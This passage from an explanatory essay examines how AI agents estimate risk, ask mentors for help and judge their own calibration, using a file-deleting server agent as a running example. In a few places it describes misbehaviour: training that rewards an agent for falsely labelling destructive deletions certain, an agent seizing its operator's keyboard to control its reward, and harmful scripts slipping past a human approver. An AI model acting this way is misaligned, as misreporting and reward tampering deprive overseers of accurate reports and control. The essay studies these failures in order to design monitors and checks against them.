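In one example, a pessimistic agent outperforms its mentor, who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin. Heads earns 1 and tails earns ½, so the mentor averages ¾. For every value of β, the agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. But the mentor already used both actions regularly, so the example shows only that the agent can choose well among familiar actions.

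The objection is stronger for new kinds of action. The theorem about unprecedented events applies to good events as well as bad ones, because the agent cannot tell them apart in advance. As β approaches 1, the agent becomes unlikely to take any action that the mentor would never take. That is acceptable for clearing a server, where a new kind of deletion has little benefit, but it would seriously limit an agent whose job was to find treatments that no doctor had tried.

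### Fallible and tired mentors

All the guarantees that involve a mentor are relative to that mentor's performance. If the mentor has a 10% chance of losing the accounts over a year, an agent with zero regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to use AI there.

A mentor can also become less reliable because the agent asks too much. Suppose the server agent handles 100 folders a day, two of which are needed. If it asks the clerk about only the 20 most doubtful, which include 90% of the needed folders, she stays fresh and recognizes 95% of the needed ones she sees. The company then loses about 0.29 needed folders a day. If the agent asks about all 100, the clerk tires and recognizes only 70% of the needed ones, so the company loses 0.6 a day, about twice as many.

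Plaut and colleagues' model leaves this out because their mentor always gives the same answer to the same input. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor's choices to be random and to depend on everything that has happened so far, which could include a long day. But they still guarantee only that the agent will match that mentor. Designers would have to limit the number of questions per day and let the remaining folders wait.

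It also matters whether the agent asks a mentor to approve an action or to choose one. Cohen and Hutter warn that a mentor who watches for danger may not recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even one the mentor would never produce. A clerk might approve a twelve-line script because each line looks harmless, even though the script deletes the accounts. If the agent asked her to clear the folder herself, she would be unlikely to write such a script by accident. The formal results assume that the mentor chooses the action, so they don't cover an agent that only asks for approval.

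### A motive to seem certain

Training can reward an agent for labeling outcomes certain. Suppose the server agent gains 1 point for each folder it deletes, loses 1 for each question it asks, and loses 250 for each needed file that people report missing during a month of training. Nobody looks for year-end files in that month. The agent then scores highest if it labels every deletion of a year-end file certain. Training favors whatever behavior scored well, so the agent can learn to do this without intending to deceive anyone.

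Designers can reduce this pressure by checking a random sample of the deletions that the agent labels certain, before it carries them out. If they check 2% of these deletions, they have to raise the penalty for a needed file from 250 points to 12,500 to keep the threshold at 0.4%, because the penalty applies only to deletions they check. The agent must also be unable to predict which deletions they will check.

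A safer design keeps the decision to ask for help out of training. In the formal results with a mentor, a fixed rule decides when to ask, so the agent can't learn to ask less because asking earns little reward. Piatrashyn and colleagues likewise used a small model without training it further on the task. If they had trained it to complete more runs without help, it could have assigned higher probabilities to the words it chose, whether or not its actions had improved.

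Fixing the rule for asking doesn't stop an agent from interfering with the people or equipment that determine its reward. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent that doesn't know whether its reward is the number an operator types at a keyboard or the operator's actual satisfaction. An ordinary Bayesian agent might seize the keyboard to find out. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would judge that plan by the model in which satisfaction matters, and so leave the keyboard alone. They describe both arguments as informal, and say the argument that an ordinary agent might seize the keyboard deserves to be taken more seriously than the argument that a pessimistic one wouldn't.

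## Whether an agent can judge the reliability of its own classification

An agent could try to estimate how often its labels are wrong. But the estimate would come from the same model as the labels, so it might be wrong too. So might any further estimate of how reliable the first one is, and this regress is harmless only in some cases.

### When doubts about doubts are harmless

Suppose the server agent's model gives a risk of 0.2% for a deletion. The agent also thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is wrong about folders of this kind, in which case the risk would be 3%. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 3%, or 0.48%, which is above the 0.4% threshold, so the agent asks. The agent might then doubt the 10%. If the right figure is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the average is still 10% and the combined risk is still 0.48%. If it is equally likely to be 5% or 25%, the average is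 15% and the combined risk is 0.62%.

However many levels of doubt there are, an agent that maximizes expected value can average them into a single number:

P(harm) = Σ P(m) × P(harm | m)

where m stands for each possibility the agent considers, including possibilities about its own errors. In 1739 David Hume argued that each new doubt about one's own judgement must weaken the original belief until nothing is left of it. That doesn't follow, because a doubt about the 10% can lower the figure as well as raise it.

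The sum covers only possibilities the agent can consider, so it can't help with the clerk's year-end files. If the designers trained a second model on the log to predict when the first one is wrong, it would predict no errors about such files, because the log contains none. A third model that checked the second would learn from the same log, so neither it nor a fourth would supply the missing hypothesis that finance needs certain files every January.

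### Why a coherent agent expects to be calibrated

A Bayesian agent may be unable to doubt its long-run calibration. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) proves this for any forecaster whose probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability, and who learns each outcome before making the next forecast.

Dawid's forecaster states the probability of rain each evening and finds out the next day whether it rained. Somebody picks a set of test days by any rule that uses only what the forecaster knew when making each forecast. The rule might select days with a forecast near 30%, or days that follow a rainy one. If the test set keeps growing, the forecaster must give probability 1 to

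(share of test days with rain) − (average forecast on test days) → 0

By the same theorem, a server agent with this kind of feedback would be certain that it is well calibrated in the long run, both overall and within subsets such as the finance directory or January.

The proof treats forecasting as a fair game. The surprise on a test day is the outcome, counted as 1 for rain and 0 for no rain, minus the forecast. The forecaster expects the next surprise to average zero, since otherwise the forecast would have been different. Dividing the surprise on the nth test day by n and adding up the results gives a running total. Each surprise has a variance of at most ¼, so the variance of the total never exceeds ¼(1 + ¼ + 1/9 + …), or about 0.41. The running total of a fair game with bounded variance converges to a finite limit with probability 1. If the surprises kept averaging 0.2, the total would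 instead grow without limit, like 0.2(1 + ½ + ⅓ + …), so the average surprise must go to zero.

Every probability in this argument is the forecaster's own, so the theorem describes only what the forecaster believes about the weather. The Bayesian agent that considered only failure rates of 0.1% and 2% had settled on 0.1%, although 0.5% of its deletions were destructive. After 20,000 deletions, it had destroyed 100 needed files. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected number is about 20, and the chance of 100 or more is less than 1 in 10³⁶. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and the 2% hypothesis fits the record even worse. The agent therefore keeps forecasting 0.1% and remains certain that its forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run.

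Dawid notes that, under weak conditions, a forecaster's belief that it is calibrated is correct if its model includes the true distribution and its prior doesn't rule that distribution out. An agent's confidence in its calibration is therefore only as justified as the assumption that its model includes the true distribution (realizability).

A coherent agent can't recalibrate itself either. Suppose that on the days when the forecaster gave a 30% chance of rain, it rained only 20% of the time. The next 30% forecast already takes that record into account, because it depends on everything the forecaster has seen. Changing it to 20% would mean giving the same event two probabilities on the same evidence. The server's designers can adjust the agent's forecasts because they don't have to share its beliefs.

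The result troubled Dawid because real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and he thought it unreasonable to give zero probability to something that could easily happen. He concluded that forecasters should treat their own probabilities as they would an outside system's, and revise or replace those probabilities if they fail. He admitted that this is incoherent and might not improve the forecasts.

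One way to apply his advice is to choose in advance how many losses would make the designers stop using the model. Suppose the server agent forecasts a 0.1% risk for each of 1,000 unrelated deletions. If those forecasts are right, the chance of losing six or more files is only about 0.06%, so the designers could set the limit at six. Reaching it would show that something was wrong with the model, but not which hypothesis was missing, and only after six files had been lost.

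In a comment published with the paper, the statistician Joseph Kadane replied that the forecaster's certainty is reasonable because it concerns the infinitely far future, and no finite record can contradict a claim about a limit. The forecaster has also supposedly decided in advance how to respond to every possible record, so has no reason to change course when one of them occurs. Kadane added that no human could make all those decisions. The server's designers can't either, so they have a good reason to keep an alarm.

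The theorem requires feedback. Suppose an agent never learns what happens to the files in a new directory, and thinks it equally likely that all of them are needed or that none are. It therefore gives each file a 50% chance of being needed. These forecasts are coherent, but the agent is certain that they are miscalibrated, because it knows that the share of files needed will be either 0% or 100%.

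### Whether this certainty is arrogant

Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, argues that theorems of this kind count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality. "Orgulity" is an old word for pride. He objects that Bayesian agents must be certain of success even at tasks where failure is typical.

Belot uses "typical" in a sense from topology, which can be explained with a game. Two players build an endless record of snowy and dry days, taking turns to add as many days as they like. Failure is typical if the second player can make a forecaster fail whatever the first player does. In a companion paper, *Failure of Calibration Is Typical*, Belot gives a winning strategy. The second player makes it snow whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeps it dry otherwise. She ends her turn once the forecasts have been off by an average of at least 25 percentage points on either the days with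 low forecasts or the days with high ones. The first player can add many ordinary days but can't stop her from doing the same again, so the forecaster never becomes calibrated.

This strategy defeats every forecasting method that gives a definite probability each day, whether or not it is Bayesian. Bayesian forecasters differ from the others in giving the whole set of failures a probability of zero.

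Belot makes a similar argument about learning the truth. Suppose the server agent records each month whether anybody opened a folder, and wants to know whether people will ever stop using it for good. No finite record can settle this. Suppose the agent is also open-minded, meaning that any record has some continuation that would raise its probability for "yes" to at least 50%, and another that would bring it back below 50%. An opponent can then alternate between such continuations and keep the agent changing its mind forever. Belot proves that typical records keep the agent changing its mind in this way, yet the agent is certain that it won't meet one.

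Belot argues that such records shouldn't be dismissed as far-fetched, as the possibility that all experience is a dream might be, because they are ordinary and the evidence eventually rules out every false one. Changing the prior doesn't remove the difficulty, because a prior that succeeds on the records where another fails will itself fail on infinitely many others.

The weak point in his argument is the topological standard. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, 2018) points out that, by this standard, it is also atypical for a fair coin to land heads half the time in the long run. The paper shows that an agent that gave zero probability to everything atypical would have to be certain that observed frequencies swing back and forth forever, coming arbitrarily close to both 0% and 100%. That certainty is at least as immodest as expecting to be calibrated.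 On the server, the agent would have to believe that the destructive share of its deletions would keep swinging forever between nearly all and nearly none.

Other philosophers have changed the theory or narrowed the complaint. Elga's *Bayesian Humility* (2016) gives up countable additivity, the rule that the probability of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events is the sum of their probabilities. Without it, an agent can doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth. *Deceptive Credences* (2020) objects that such an agent isn't modest, because it can become certain of something false. Huttegger (2015) regards convergence on claims about observations as "a minimal desideratum for learning from experience". Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, shows that convergence is topologically typical for several classes of simpler questions, but that every sufficiently complex class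 contains questions for which it isn't.

Belot's argument about convergence doesn't apply to whether anyone will need a file within a year, which is one of the simple questions because the answer is known after a year. Dawid's result is the more serious concern for the server agent. The agent is certain that it is well calibrated, but this certainty comes from the laws of probability and would be the same if its model were badly wrong.

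### A reserve for "none of the above"

An agent could reserve some probability for the possibility that all its hypotheses are false, which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. Suppose the server agent gives 99% to hypotheses that predict a 0.1% risk and 1% to the catch-all. To calculate the overall risk, it also needs the probability of harm if all its hypotheses are false, and the catch-all doesn't provide one. If the designers assume 50%, the overall risk is 0.6% and the agent asks. If they assume 10%, the overall risk is 0.2% and the agent deletes the folder.

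The agent also needs to know how probable its past record would be under the catch-all hypothesis. If the catch-all predicts a 50% chance of harm each time, ten harmless deletions cut its odds by a factor of about 1,000, and the reserve is almost gone before the agent reaches the finance directory. If the catch-all predicts past deletions as well as the best hypothesis does but gives the next one a 50% chance of harm, the reserve never shrinks, and the agent asks about every folder.

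A catch-all that makes definite predictions can be useful. If the agent that settled on 0.1% had also considered "some other fixed rate", it would have ended up near the true 0.5%. But this catch-all is an ordinary hypothesis that somebody thought of in advance, and it still includes nothing about finance. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent also relied on definite hypotheses, in which disaster follows the first occurrence of a new event.

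### Agents that know they are unaware of something

Models of unawareness describe agents that know their list of possibilities is incomplete. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) adds an "explore" action to a Markov decision process. Exploring may reveal an action the agent didn't know about. The agent starts with an assumed probability that each attempt will succeed, which can depend on how many attempts have failed and how many actions remain undiscovered.

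In one example, the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and how much reward it would bring, but not what it is. The chance of finding it on attempt t is 1/(t + 1)². The chance of never finding it is then

(1 − ¼)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = ½

so half of all such searches fail even if they go on forever. If the chance were 1/(t + 1) instead, the agent would eventually find the action, with a 99% chance of doing so within 99 attempts. Halpern and colleagues work out when an agent can learn to act almost as well as possible, and how long it takes. Their version of R-max succeeds whenever success is possible, even if the agent doesn't know how many actions are missing.

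Designers can use this result to decide whether a search is worth continuing. They could treat an open question to the finance staff, such as "Is there anything unusual about these files?", as an attempt to discover a missing hypothesis. But someone still has to estimate the chance of success, and the estimate may be wrong. Exploring in this model also leaves the state of the world unchanged. Halpern and colleagues consider unknown states less of a problem than unknown actions because an agent can decide what to do when it reaches a new state, but on the server that may be too late.

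In *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) study an agent that can reach states it didn't know existed. The agent initially gives each new state the average value of the states it already knows. The researchers prove that the agent's total regret grows more slowly than the number of runs, so its average regret per run goes to zero.

The proof relies on the paper's "homeland condition", under which unknown states are very likely to be no better than the average known state. This makes the average an optimistic estimate for unknown states, as the learning method requires. The paper also shows that scaling the average down can break the proof, so designers can't simply make the agent more cautious. Each run also returns the agent to the same starting state. An agent that had destroyed the only copy of the accounts could not start again,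 and the average would be a poor estimate of the value of its state.

### Partial descriptions of the world

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, weakens the realizability assumption. An ordinary hypothesis gives a probability for every outcome, so a hypothesis that is right about temporary files is still false if it is wrong about finance files. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of those probabilities unspecified.

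In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) model an agent that makes repeated decisions. For each action, a hypothesis allows a set of probability distributions over what the agent will observe. The hypothesis is true if the actual distribution always lies in that set, whatever has happened before. Several hypotheses can be true at once. In one example, a robot's movements follow fairly predictable odds, but the behavior of the people around it doesn't. A useful hypothesis can describe the robot's movements precisely and allow many different distributions for the people's behavior.

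The server agent could hypothesize that deleting a temporary file with a verified second copy is harmless, and that the risk of any other deletion may be anything from 0 to 100%. This hypothesis can be true even if nobody has thought of the year-end. Under the worst-case rule, the agent deletes the temporary files that have verified copies and asks about the rest.

The agent has to learn which hypotheses are true. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) contrasts this with smoothed online learning, where the learner knows the set of distributions in advance. Appel and Kosoy measure success by comparing the agent with a true hypothesis M:

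regret = T × (best worst-case reward under M) − (agent's expected total reward)

where T is the number of decisions. When regret grows more slowly than T, the agent's average reward eventually comes close to what M guarantees, or exceeds it. In some of the cases they study, regret grows roughly with √T.

The class still has to contain a true hypothesis that is informative enough to be useful. A hypothesis that allows every distribution is always true, but an agent relying on it would ask about every file. If every more informative hypothesis in the class implied that old temporary files are harmless even without a second copy, the clerk's file would make them all false.

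The guarantee also concerns total reward, so it doesn't rule out a single disaster. Each reward lies between 0 and 1, so losing the accounts in one decision adds at most 1 to the regret for it. If the loss damages all later decisions, a hypothesis that predicts good results afterwards is false. Appel and Kosoy add that their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

### Trust in one's own future beliefs

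Dawid's forecaster knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs, but a real program doesn't, and it usually can't predict its own later output without running itself. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before they have been proved or disproved, including statements about its own future probabilities.

The program treats its probabilities as prices in a market. A ticket for a statement pays 1 if the statement is true, so a price of 0.3 means a probability of 30%. The program sets prices so that no trading strategy that a computer can run efficiently can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If only 20% of the statements priced at 0.3 kept turning out to be true, a simple strategy could keep profiting by selling tickets for them. The program therefore has to correct such errors eventually,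 even without a hypothesis that explains them.

The same condition produces a kind of self-trust. Roughly, if the program supposes that it will later give a statement a probability of at least 90%, it gives the statement at least about 90% now. The program can also handle statements that depend on its own forecasts, like the snow in Belot's game. If a statement is true exactly when the program gives it a probability below 50%, that probability approaches 50%.

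These results hold only in the limit. No general method can calculate how long a given error will last, and the program that Garrabrant and colleagues describe is far too slow for practical use. The server agent could make its next 250 deletions before the error is corrected. A trading strategy also profits only once the outcomes are known, so the program can't learn from losses that nobody reports.

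### A separate check

Designers can also add a check that they build and test separately from the agent. Suppose the agent wrongly labels 5% of needed folders as certain to be harmless, and the check also misses 5%. The share that both miss rises with the correlation between their errors, from 0.25% if the errors are independent to 5% if they always coincide.

| Correlation between the errors | Needed folders that both miss |
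|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% |
| 0.3 | 1.7% |
| 1 | 5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the share that gets through. Using a model from another company doesn't guarantee a low correlation, since the three programming agents agreed on wrong forecasts for about three-quarters of the attempts.

Different information is likely to help more than a different model. A program that searches the backups for an identical copy of each file doesn't use the agent's beliefs about age or folder type, so it can catch the clerk's file. Its errors have other causes, such as a corrupt backup that still appears in the index. But if the agent also relies on that index, both will make the same mistake.

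The designers can compare the check's results with known outcomes, so they don't need another model to verify it. They have to test it together with the agent, because separate error rates don't show how often both are wrong about the same folder. To be 95% confident that the agent and the check would both miss fewer than 0.4% of the same needed folders, they need to test 748 needed folders without finding one that both miss. If one folder in ten is needed, that means testing about 7,500 folders. The result applies only to folders like those in the sample.
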